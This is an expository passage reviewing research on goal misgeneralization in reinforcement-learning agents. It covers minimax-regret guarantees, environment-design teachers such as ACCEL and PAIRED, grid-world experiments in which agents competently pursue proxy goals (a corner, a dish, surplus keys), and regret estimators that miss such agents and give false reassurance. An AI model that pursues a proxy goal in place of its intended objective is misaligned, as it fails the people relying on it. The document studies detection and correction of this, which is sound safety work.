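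The theorem can rule out a proxy goal only for an agent that does well on every level in the level space. A mouse might head for the cheese in every maze but get lost in one particular spiral, which random generation would produce once in a million draws. Its worst-case regret would be above 0.9, so the theorem could not rule out a proxy goal, even though the mouse has none. Most real agents have some serious weakness of this sort.

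A tester could require low regret on a smaller set of levels, since the theorem holds for any level space. If a mouse had a regret of at most 0.02 in every maze with cheese within 5 steps, it could not be giving up much reward to go to the corner in those mazes. Extending this conclusion to mazes with more distant cheese would require assuming that the mouse's goal does not depend on the length of the path.

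In Corollary 3, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add the converse of Theorem 2, showing that a policy is within ε of optimal on every distribution over the level space if and only if its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. The converse holds because a policy within ε of optimal on every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε, which is within ε of the minimum since regret is never negative.

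They conclude that anyone who wants to identify all the policies that never suffer from goal misgeneralization should use minimax regret. They add that other training methods might find some of these policies but would not be certain to find them all. This description of the set is too broad. The corollary covers only policies that never fall far short for any reason, which excludes the mouse that gets lost in the spiral, even though it never pursues a wrong goal. An agent can also behave well in a particular deployment without having low worst-case regret, since that deployment may contain no spirals.

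### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 depends on four conditions besides successful training:

- The level space contains levels that expose the proxy. If every level is non-distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret everywhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result in a different formal setting: training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.
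- The designer's reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases.
- The teacher finds levels close to the worst ones for the agent.
- The policy observes which level it is in.

If the level space or the reward fails to meet its condition, the search can miss a proxy goal entirely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee remains when the other two conditions are only partly met.

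### Agents that cannot tell levels apart

Step 1 of the proof combines the best policy for each level into a single policy. An agent can follow this combined policy only if it can tell the levels apart.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in the first maze and at the right end in the second. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the correct end and −1 at the wrong one. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in the first maze and 2 in the second. An agent that flips a coin gets an average return of 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

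*Irreducible regret* is regret that no single policy can remove, because the agent cannot observe which level it is in. Its size depends on how often each level occurs. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for a choice between two actions when there are two possible hidden states, each with a different best action:

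irreducible regret = min(p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two states, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses from choosing the wrong action in each. The loss from a wrong turn in the T-mazes is 2, so the irreducible regret is 1 if the mazes are equally common. If 90% have the goal on the left, it falls to 0.2, the smaller of 1.8 and 0.2. Meng and colleagues also show that irreducible regret is zero whenever one action is best in every state the agent might be in, since the agent then doesn't need to know which state it is in.

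Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to such environments. It considers only policies that the agent can carry out, meaning those that treat identical-looking situations alike. A policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is then within ε + g of the best such policy at deployment, where

g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret over the level space) − (irreducible regret of the deployment distribution)

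The T-mazes show that the extra term g can be a real loss. The lowest worst-case regret is 1. If 90% of the mazes at deployment have the goal on the left, the irreducible regret is 0.2, so g is 0.8. The coin-flipping agent satisfies the minimax objective exactly and gets an average return of 0. An agent that always turned left would get 0.8, so the coin-flipper falls short by 0.8, the most the theorem allows.

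This term can keep the bound from ruling out a proxy goal. Beukman and colleagues add ordinary mazes to the level space, which the agent can tell apart from the T-mazes. Reaching the goal in an ordinary maze earns 0.9, so regret there is at most 0.9. Suppose a mouse flips a coin in the T-mazes and walks to an empty corner in all the ordinary ones. Its worst-case regret is 1, the lowest that any policy can achieve, so it satisfies the minimax objective. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, which one policy can solve with no irreducible regret, g is 1. The bound then allows a larger loss than the mouse could incur, so it doesn't rule out any behavior there.

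In this example, no agent can have a worst-case regret below 1 if the level space includes both T-mazes. When the agent observes the level, the minimum is zero, so a policy close to the minimum has low regret on every level. When information is hidden, a policy can be close to the minimum and still have high regret on some levels. Low worst-case regret would still be reassuring if an agent could achieve it here, because an agent's average regret is at least as large as its shortfall from the best policy it could follow.

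Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of minimax problems instead of one. The first solution fixes the agent's behaviour in any situation it could encounter in the highest-regret levels, which here are the T-mazes. The next round minimizes worst-case regret over the remaining levels without changing that behaviour, and the process repeats until it has covered every level. They prove that each round keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret over the remaining levels. In the example, the mouse would keep choosing at random in the T-mazes but would have to learn to reach the goal in the ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like this could repair the guarantee against goal misgeneralization.

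The standard cheese maze doesn't have this problem, because the mouse's input shows the whole maze.

### Teachers that miss the worst levels

The two main theorems use the same ε, but the worst-case regret standard is much harder to meet than the average one. A mouse with a worst-case regret of at most 0.02 is always within 0.02 of the best average in training, but the corner mouse meets the average standard without meeting the regret standard. Comparing the theorems therefore does not establish that regret-driven training produces a better agent for the same effort.

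A version of Theorem 2 for imperfect teachers allows a fairer comparison. Suppose that training ends with the agent's average return within ε of the best possible on the teacher's levels, and that its average regret on those levels is within δ of the highest it could have on any distribution of levels. Its regret is then at most ε on the teacher's levels and at most ε + δ on any other distribution, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that it is within ε + δ of optimal at deployment. They prove a similar bound, ε + η, for a teacher that responds to every possible policy with levels whose average regret is within η of the highest possible for that policy.

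In the version with δ, as in Theorem 1, ε measures the shortfall on the levels that the agent trains on. The two versions differ only in how those levels are chosen. Under a fixed distribution, the levels where the corner mouse fails make up only 1% of its training. A teacher with a δ of 0.05 would have to supply levels on which the corner mouse's average regret was above 0.85. The mouse would then fall short of the best average by far more than 0.02, so training could not end there. Any agent that training could end with would lose at most 0.07 at deployment.

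This argument depends on δ being small. Suppose the teacher supplies only mazes with the cheese in the corner. The corner mouse is perfect in all of them, so ε is zero, but δ is more than 0.9 because the teacher misses all the mazes in which the mouse does badly. The bound is still correct in this case, but it is practically useless. Nobody can calculate δ without knowing the agent's regret in its worst level, which is what the search was supposed to find. A search that returns no high-regret levels is therefore weak evidence of low worst-case regret, unless there is an independent reason to trust the teacher.

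Mixing in random levels weakens the guarantee too. Jiang and colleagues analysed training in which a regret-maximizing teacher picks a share p of the levels and the rest are random. For returns between 0 and 1, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum. This margin is 0.02 if the teacher picks 99% of the levels. If it picks half, the margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. They also showed that for every p there are environments where the true margin is within a constant factor of this bound. In robust prioritized level replay, the agent never learns from the random levels, so p is effectively 1 and the margin is 0.

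Training also has to get close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) think methods such as PAIRED, in which both the agent and the teacher are neural networks, are unlikely to reach the equilibrium that the methods' guarantees require. They replaced the teacher's network with a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of levels, and proved that a version of this method converges.

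However, Monette and colleagues' method converges to a locally optimal policy, one that small adjustments to the network would not noticeably improve. Such a policy may still have high regret in some levels, and Theorem 2 does not cover policies whose worst-case regret is far above the minimum. In their experiments, they also dropped some of the convergence proof's assumptions because the agents performed better without them.

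## What happened when regret search met agents with a known proxy goal?

Real training may not meet the theorem's conditions, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments. They built three small worlds, each with a known proxy goal, and compared domain randomization with regret-driven search while making the levels that expose the proxy progressively rarer.

### Three worlds with a built-in proxy

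The first world is the cheese maze with the corner proxy. The other two have the same grid size and 128-step limit.

In the second world, *cheese on a dish*, the maze also contains a dish. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for the dish, but reaching either ends the episode. In most training levels the cheese is on the dish, so "go to the dish" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The researchers deliberately made the dish more prominent in the mouse's input, which is a stack of grids that each mark where one kind of object is. Six identical grids mark the dish, and only one marks the cheese.

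The third world, *keys and chests*, is a new version of the one that Langosco and colleagues built. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for each chest it opens. Keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the distinguishing ones, where a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on keys it can't use.

| World | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
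| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

For each world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one generator for the usual levels and another for the distinguishing ones. A share α of the training levels came from the second generator. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and added runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

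The generators follow simple rules, so they sort levels only approximately. For example, the second generator occasionally puts the cheese in the corner or behind walls. Even a perfect mouse would fail in some of the test levels, so the score of the agents trained with a share of 100% is a realistic benchmark.

Keys and chests is the hardest of the three tests for a regret-driven search, because a mouse that collects surplus keys may only delay its reward, while a mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there loses all of it. Opening each of three chests 30 steps late, as in the earlier example, reduces the discounted reward by only 0.09 from a possible 2.94, at the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments. The regret is large only if the detours are so long that the episode ends before the mouse has opened all the chests.

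### Training methods and regret estimators

The researchers compared domain randomization, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, using the same kind of neural network and the same learning algorithm for all three. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in keys and chests. In the corner world, the researchers repeated each configuration with eight random seeds. They report averages over seeds.

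The step counts include only the steps that agents learned from. The two regret-based methods also require playing new levels to score them, so they use about three times as many steps in total. Their runs took about twice as long as those with domain randomization.

Both regret-based methods kept a store of 4,096 levels and drew new random levels from the same mixture as domain randomization. ACCEL could also edit the stored levels, but in the main experiments the edits could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, so it could only make variants of distinguishing levels it had already drawn.

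Abdel Sadek and colleagues paired each of these methods with two regret estimators:

- The *max-latest estimator* takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts its current average return there. It needs no knowledge of the environment, so it represents what current methods can do.
- The *oracle-latest estimator* replaces the highest return so far with the best achievable return, which a graph algorithm calculates exactly. It represents a better estimator than is generally available.

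The exact calculation is simple in the cheese worlds, but in keys and chests the algorithm has to compare 21,600 orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. This is feasible only because the worlds are small and their rules are fully known.

### Where domain randomization fails

Agents trained with domain randomization earned low returns on the test levels unless training included enough distinguishing levels. The share had to reach about 10% in the corner world and in keys and chests, but 1% was enough in the dish world.

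Each training level ran for 128 steps, so 200 million steps correspond to about 1.6 million levels. If 1% of those levels had randomly placed cheese, a mouse in the corner world would have trained on roughly 16,000 such mazes, which was still too few.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, but they did not try smaller nonzero shares. The newer results show that the necessary share varies between environments, so a designer can't assume that a small percentage of varied levels will be enough.

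In these experiments, training for good average performance did produce policies that pursue the proxy, at least in worlds designed to encourage this. The first theorem shows only that this can happen.

### Evidence that these were goal failures

A low return on the test levels could also mean that the agents were unskilled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore took two further measurements.

On the usual levels, where the proxy and the intended goal agree, returns in the two cheese worlds were high for every training method and every share. Returns were also high in keys and chests, except for agents that had trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, and so had never seen a level with scarce keys. The low test scores elsewhere therefore did not come from a general inability to navigate a maze.

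The second measurement was the *proxy return* on the distinguishing levels, which is the score an agent would get if the proxy were the reward. The mouse scored 1 for its first visit to the corner in one world and 1 for reaching the dish in another. The researchers couldn't easily write down a proxy reward for the world with keys and chests, so they measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels have only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests the mouse is collecting them for their own sake. No agent trained on any of these scores.

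Where agents earned little of the designer's reward, they earned high proxy returns. A mouse that was merely lost would not have done well on the proxy. This is good evidence of goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, because the agents behaved competently but pursued something other than the reward.

The evidence is strongest in the dish world. In the usual levels, the cheese and the dish lie together on a random square, so the mouse has practised walking to every part of the maze and can presumably still reach the cheese when the two are apart. Each episode also ends when the mouse reaches either object, which distinguishes a mouse that passes up the cheese for the dish from a lost mouse that reaches neither.

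In the corner world, a mouse trained almost entirely on the usual levels has practised only routes to the top-left corner. Its high proxy return shows that it can still follow those routes when the cheese is elsewhere, but not that it could find cheese at the bottom right if it tried. The mouse may lack practice at moving down and to the right, so its failure may not count as goal misgeneralization under the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues.

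Both measurements are averages over many levels. They describe an agent's general tendency and do not classify its failure in any particular maze.

### How rare the levels can be for regret-driven search

The regret-based methods succeeded with much smaller shares of distinguishing levels than domain randomization did. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that found the cheese when the share was 1%, a tenth of what domain randomization needed. Some still worked at lower shares.

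The best combination was ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator, which was very robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Prioritized level replay with the max-latest estimator was generally the least robust. It has a less flexible teacher and a less accurate measure of regret.

ACCEL drew about one batch of new random levels for each batch it trained on, or roughly 1.6 million random levels in a cheese-world run. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of them would have come from the generator of distinguishing levels. In the corner world, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting square but not the position of the cheese. A run would therefore have included only about 16 cheese positions from that generator, yet the agents also did well in test mazes with the cheese in other places.

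To find out why the methods worked, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the proportion of distinguishing levels among those the teacher selected for training. It was higher than in the underlying mixture in every case except keys and chests with the max-latest estimator. Since each regret-based method started from the same mixture as domain randomization, the increase came from selecting levels with high estimated regret.

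The test results suggest roughly how much the teacher increased the share of distinguishing levels. If agents in the corner world need these levels to make up about 10% of their training, whichever method chooses the levels, then a teacher that succeeds when their underlying share is 1% must raise it about tenfold. A smaller increase may be enough, because the teacher can repeat the particular mazes in which the mouse still fails. The increase should also shrink once the mouse learns to find the cheese, because its regret in those mazes then falls and the teacher stops prioritizing them.

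The teachers in the experiments did not match the ideal teacher in the second theorem, for which the underlying share would not matter. The proportion they chose fell as the underlying share fell, and each method failed below some threshold. For ACCEL with exact regret, this threshold was below the smallest positive share tested.

### A teacher that did worse than chance

In keys and chests, agents trained using ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse on the test levels than agents trained by domain randomization. The teacher did not raise the share of distinguishing levels, although these were the levels where the agents wasted time on surplus keys.

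ACCEL worked well in the same world when it used the exact best return. Only the estimator differed between the two sets of runs, so the problem was the estimate of regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with only three chests, so the highest return so far was a poor estimate of the best possible return. They suggest that ACCEL suffered more than prioritized level replay because its greater flexibility increased the effect of biased estimates.

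This failure supports the explanation that the earlier successes seem to come from the choice of levels rather than another feature of these methods, such as replaying stored levels. Agents usually learned the intended goal when the teacher chose more distinguishing levels, and regret-driven training gave no advantage when it did not.

A search can also give false reassurance. In keys and chests, the most complex of the three worlds and the only one with a multi-stage task, a tester who relied on the max-latest estimator would have seen few of the levels that expose the proxy goal, even though the agents were pursuing it.

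### Whether longer training would be enough

Training an agent for longer could give it more experience of rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training in the dish world, where domain randomization had done best. They extended the regret-based runs to 500 million steps and the domain randomization runs to 1.5 billion, with three seeds for each configuration.

At a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish as training continued. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best average and so leave less room for it to pursue the proxy. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization did worse than most of the regret-based methods had done within 200 million.

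The comparison is fair to domain randomization, which did worse even with two and a half times as many steps as the regret-based methods. Those methods had played about 600 million steps by that point, including steps used only to score levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that regret-based methods are both more efficient and qualitatively more effective in this world. The evidence for greater efficiency is clear, but the evidence for a qualitative difference is weaker, because even the longest runs contained few distinguishing levels when the share of such levels was very low. At a share of 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps include about 1,200 of them. An agent trained at 0.1% meets more than that in its first 200 million steps and still goes for the dish at that point. Domain randomization might therefore also succeed at 0.01%, but only after far more training than in the longest runs.

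A later theoretical result points the same way. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied an idealized learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. They measure complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when a wider range of settings of the neural network gives nearly the same performance. In their theory, a simple policy with higher regret can win at first, and a more complex policy with lower regret replaces it after about n\* episodes, where

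n\* / log n\* = δλ / δG

Here δλ is the difference in complexity between the two policies, and δG is the difference in their average regret on the training levels.

Under domain randomization, a mouse that pursues a proxy loses reward only in the distinguishing levels, so δG is roughly proportional to their share. If they become ten times rarer, the formula predicts that the mouse will need slightly more than ten times as many episodes to abandon the proxy. In the dish world, the mouse abandoned the proxy after 200 million steps when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At 0.01%, it would need more than 2 billion steps, which is longer than the longest runs. A regret-driven teacher chooses more distinguishing levels, which increases δG, so the mouse abandons the proxy sooner.

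This application of the formula is speculative. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how their idealized learner relates to ordinary training, and they did not test very small shares of levels with randomly placed cheese. They tested the general pattern in a simplified corner world without inner walls, with shares of 40% to 70%. The agents typically learned in three stages. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it was on the way, and finally took a shortest path to the cheese wherever it was. In 25 runs with a share of 60%, the average complexity estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

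Some agents skipped the corner-seeking stage, especially when the cheese was placed randomly more often and the discount factor was higher. But the stage appeared in many runs even though the cheese was in a random place about half the time. Whether an agent appears to have a proxy goal can depend on when its training stops, and a goal failure found partway through training may disappear without any special search.

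### A more prominent proxy

In the dish world, the researchers could also adjust how strongly an agent is drawn to the proxy. They varied the number of grids that mark the dish in the mouse's input while leaving the task and rewards unchanged.

When only one grid marked the dish, just as one marked the cheese, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even at small shares. Adding more grids that marked the dish made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. The regret-based methods performed about as well as before.

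The thresholds of 10% and 1% therefore depend on the details of the input as well as on how often the two goals require different behavior. A designer can't calculate a safe share from the training levels alone, because the same levels may be enough when the maze is presented one way but not another.

The teachers chose almost the same proportion of distinguishing levels however many grids marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a more prominent dish may change how an agent responds to training but doesn't stop the teacher from finding high-regret levels. This is expected from the definition of regret, since the reward lost by going to the dish instead of the cheese doesn't depend on how the dish looks to the mouse.

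In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found a similar effect of prominence without redundant inputs. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The training object's shape generally influenced these choices more than its colour, although either would have identified the object equally well during training.

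Brown and Young also trained some agents on a second object after the first, and found that a preference for features of the first object persisted. If a search begins only after an agent has learned a proxy, retraining might therefore leave some of the old preference in place. However, the second-stage mazes in those runs contained only the new object, so the agents never lost reward by pursuing the old one. An agent does lose reward when it pursues the proxy in a distinguishing level, so the old preference may be easier to remove there.

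### The search did not supply the diagnosis

The researchers counted how many of the chosen levels were distinguishing by using rules they had written with the proxy in mind, not the regret scores. A level counted as distinguishing if the cheese was outside the corner, the cheese and the dish were on different squares, or there were ten keys and three chests. The researchers also had to name the proxy before they could measure proxy returns.

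In the corner world with a share of 1%, someone who did not know the proxy could still have learned from the store that the mouse had trouble with mazes where the cheese was outside the corner. Such mazes would have been much more common among the levels chosen for training than among random ones. But that person could not have learned why the mouse had trouble, because a mouse that headed for the cheese but had learned only to move up and left would also have had high regret in many of these mazes.

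Elliott and colleagues faced the same limitation even though they could calculate regret exactly. Sudden drops in regret showed when an agent's behaviour changed, but to identify the new behaviour, they had to compare the agent's choices in all 14,520 possible situations with descriptions they had written of each stage.

An agent that trains repeatedly on levels where it does badly can improve whether it has the wrong goal or lacks a skill, so the teacher did not have to distinguish the two cases. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that regret-driven training can correct a proxy goal than that regret-driven search can detect one. The researchers could attribute the agents' failures in these worlds to a proxy because they had built the proxy in and measured how well the agents pursued it.

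No independent team appears to have replicated the comparison so far. The closest follow-up, by Elliott and colleagues, shares an author with the original study and does not use a regret-driven teacher. Mead and colleagues have since proposed a new regret estimator, but they tested it on how well agents solved unfamiliar mazes, without a known proxy goal. The evidence that regret-driven training corrects proxy goals still comes mainly from one team's experiments in three small grid worlds.

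## Do practical regret estimates notice an agent that pursues a proxy competently?

Most regret-driven searches can't calculate exact regret, so they estimate the best achievable return, usually from the agent's own past returns or forecasts. This makes proxy goals hard to find. A mouse that always goes to the wrong place never collects the reward, so its history contains little evidence that it could have.

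### The critic and the scores

Several of the estimates rely on a *critic*, a part of the agent's neural network. Given the current situation s, the critic outputs V̂(s), a forecast of the return, which is the discounted reward the agent will collect from s to the end of the episode. Training moves the forecasts towards what the agent then collects, so the critic forecasts the return of the agent as it now behaves, not that of an ideal agent. If a mouse always walks past cheese, an accurate critic forecasts no reward even when the cheese is two steps away.

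After each step, the training algorithm compares the forecast with what happened. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

It is positive if the step turned out better than the forecast and negative if it turned out worse. Adding up the errors from step t onwards, with later ones counting for less, gives an estimate of the *advantage*:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

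λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the critic's forecasts for steps after t cancel out, and the advantage is the return the agent collected from step t onwards minus the return the critic forecast at step t.

The common scores for ranking levels are these:

- *Absolute value loss* is the average of |Aₜ| over the steps of an episode. It is large whenever the critic was wrong, in either direction. The original version of prioritized level replay used it.
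- *Positive value loss* is the average of max(Aₜ, 0). It counts only the steps where the agent did better than the critic forecast.
- *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, is the average of R_max − V̂(sₜ), where R_max is the highest return that the agent has ever collected in that level.
- PAIRED's *two-agent difference* is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It doesn't use a critic.
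- *Learnability* is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. It isn't meant to estimate regret. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and it is zero when the agent always or never succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues introduced positive value loss and MaxMC because absolute value loss does not generally correspond to regret and can push training towards policies with erratic results. They warned that positive value loss is highly biased, since it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. MaxMC reduces this bias by using the highest return the agent has achieved so far on the level.

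The max-latest estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used is similar to MaxMC, but it subtracts the agent's measured average return instead of a predicted one, so it doesn't need a critic.

### A mouse that never touches the cheese

A simple example shows what scores a competent agent with the wrong goal would get. The numbers are illustrative and follow from the formulas, not an experiment. Suppose a mouse has played one maze 50 times. The cheese was within easy reach but away from the top-left corner, and the mouse walked straight to the corner every time. At a discount factor of 0.999, cheese is worth almost the same wherever it lies, so let each success count as 1. Also let λ be 1 and the critic's forecast stay constant during an episode.

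An exact solver finds a path to the cheese, so it gives the maze a regret of 1, the highest possible. The other scores depend partly on the critic's predictions.

If the critic has learned that this mouse gets no reward on this level, it correctly predicts a return of zero. The advantage is then zero at every step, and so are both value losses. The highest return recorded on the level is also zero, so MaxMC and max-latest are zero. Learnability is zero because the mouse never succeeds.

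A critic trained mostly on mazes with the cheese in the corner may predict a higher return, say 0.9. The mouse again gets nothing, so the advantage is −0.9 at every step. Positive value loss replaces these negative advantages with zeros, so its score stays at 0. MaxMC is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which ranks the maze below those the mouse has mastered.

Absolute value loss is 0.9 in this case, so it is the only one of the agent's own scores that reflects the failure. But it measures the critic's error, so it falls to zero as the critic learns to predict zero return in this maze, even if the mouse still goes to the corner. Jiang and colleagues had good reasons to replace absolute value loss, but doing so also removed this signal.

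With λ below 1, positive value loss can rise slightly above zero. If the forecast rises as the mouse approaches the corner, each rise counts as a positive prediction error. The negative error at the end carries less weight in the earlier steps, so the score reflects the mouse's progress towards the wrong place.

PAIRED's difference depends on the antagonist. It is 1, the same as the exact regret, if the antagonist has fetched the cheese at least once, and 0 if the antagonist goes to the corner too. Both agents train on the same levels with the same reward for reaching the goal, so they may well learn the same proxy.

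### One lucky run and a clumsier mouse

Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese by accident in one of its 50 attempts. Its success rate is then 0.02, which an accurate critic predicts. The advantage is 0.98 in the successful attempt and −0.02 in the others. Averaged over the attempts, positive value loss is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. The record rises to 1, so MaxMC and max-latest rise to 0.98.

A useful comparison is a fumbling mouse that heads for the cheese but gets lost in half its attempts, so its success rate is 0.5. The table gives the scores when the critic is accurate.

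| Score | Corner mouse, no success in 50 | Corner mouse, 1 success in 50 | Fumbling mouse, 25 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Absolute value loss | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| PAIRED, antagonist has reached the cheese | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
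| PAIRED, antagonist never has | 0 | −0.02 | −0.50 |

Positive value loss and learnability are equal in every column. With an accurate, constant forecast of p, a success happens with probability p and produces an advantage of 1 − p, while a failure contributes nothing, so the average is p(1 − p), which is also the learnability score. Both scores rank the fumbling mouse's maze far above the corner mouse's, although the corner mouse loses about twice as much reward.

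The scores that use a record behave differently. They are zero until the first success and almost exactly right after it. Subtracting the max-latest estimate from the true regret shows why:

true regret − estimate = V\*(θ) − R_max

The regret estimate is too low by the difference between the best possible return and the agent's best return so far. It includes only the part of the loss that the agent has avoided at least once.

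How soon the first success comes depends on the fault. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A mouse that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A corner mouse that strays onto the cheese once in a thousand attempts has a 0.5% chance in five attempts and needs 693 for an even chance. Until the first success, nothing leads the search to store the maze or return to it.

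Estimates that rely on the agent's own results therefore favour faults that the agent sometimes avoids. They can miss a lack of skill as well as a wrong goal, since a mouse that wants the cheese but never finds it has the same zero scores. A corner mouse that often wanders, on the other hand, may soon reach the cheese and set a record. But skill at pursuing a proxy tends to make failure more regular, because a mouse that reaches the corner more reliably is less likely to find cheese elsewhere by accident.

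The same property makes these scores good at rejecting impossible levels. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) used MaxMC to select combinations of a maze and an instruction, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Only 2.7% of their randomly drawn combinations were solvable, but the solvable share of the stored combinations rose to nearly 100% during training. When 97% of combinations are impossible, a record of zero is good evidence that a given one is. The record is also zero in a cheese maze where the mouse has never tried to reach the cheese, but there it is poor evidence that the maze is impossible.

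MaxMC can even rank a maze the mouse has mastered above one where the mouse always ignores the cheese. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe the record as undiscounted, but the critic's forecast is discounted, so a maze where the mouse always takes the shortest path to cheese 40 steps away has an average MaxMC score of about 0.02 instead of zero.

### Why the cheese worlds were forgiving

Max-latest increased the share of distinguishing levels in both cheese worlds, although the calculation seems to imply that a sampled estimator would fail against a known proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't examine why it worked there, but their set-up suggests some likely reasons.

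After one success, however slow, the regret estimate is within 0.12 of the true regret. Even a mouse that reaches the cheese on the last of its 128 steps gets a return of 0.999¹²⁷, so the record is at least 0.88, and the best possible return is at most 1.

Accidental successes are also fairly likely in these worlds, because the grid has only 169 squares and the mouse moves almost at random early in training. The training algorithm includes a small bonus for unpredictable actions, so the mouse is slower to settle into a fixed route. Any success during this period stays on record as long as the level remains in the store. When the mouse later learns to walk straight to the corner, its average return in that maze falls to zero while the record stays near 1, so the estimated regret rises.

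The estimate doesn't need to be accurate either, because the teacher uses only the rank order of the scores. A competent corner mouse has mastered the usual mazes, so the estimated regret on those mazes is close to zero. A distinguishing maze with one recorded success has an estimate near 0.9 and goes to the top of the ranking.

This explanation implies that max-latest should work poorly when distinguishing levels are very rare, because the mouse has fewer chances to succeed by accident. The weak results of prioritized level replay with max-latest fit this prediction. But rare levels are also harder for any teacher to find, so those results don't isolate the effect of accidental successes.

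### Why keys and chests were not

In keys and chests, the mouse needs a much luckier run to bring the record close to the best possible return. The return is the sum of the rewards for up to three chests, so a run that opens only one leaves the record far below that maximum.

The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because each opening uses up a key and there are either three keys or three chests. In the usual levels it can use its three keys on any of ten chests, but in the distinguishing levels it has to find all three chests to reach that maximum, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

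An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the best route in a distinguishing level opens chests at steps 10, 20 and 30, for a return of 2.94. A mouse that gathers surplus keys typically opens only two, at steps 60 and 100, for a return of 1.85, so its true regret is 1.09. In its best run so far, it opened two chests at steps 40 and 80, for a return of 1.89, so the max-latest estimate is only 0.04.

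Suppose that in one of the usual levels the mouse opens three chests in half its runs and two in the other half. The difference between its best run and its average run is about 0.5, so the teacher ranks this level above the distinguishing level, even though the mouse loses about twice as much reward there. Errors in the estimate can therefore reverse the ranking, whereas in the cheese worlds they didn't matter because they left it mostly intact.

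Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the bonus for unpredictable actions ten times higher in keys and chests than in the cheese worlds, but the extra randomness did not solve the problem. An agent moving randomly can reach one piece of cheese, but it will seldom visit three chests efficiently.

The reversal also helps explain why ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. ACCEL's edits couldn't turn usual levels into distinguishing ones. If usual levels with erratic results rank highest, editing them produces more usual levels, and ACCEL adds the ones with erratic results to its store. Prioritized level replay uses the same faulty scores but can't edit high-scoring levels to make more like them.

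Max-latest doesn't use a critic, so the fault here comes from the record. A study of robot navigation found that scores that do use a critic have another weakness.

### Scores that follow success instead of regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined whether the popular scores pick out useful levels. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot senses distances with a laser scanner, so it never sees the whole map. They wanted to know why existing regret-based methods had failed to beat domain randomization in the multi-robot version.

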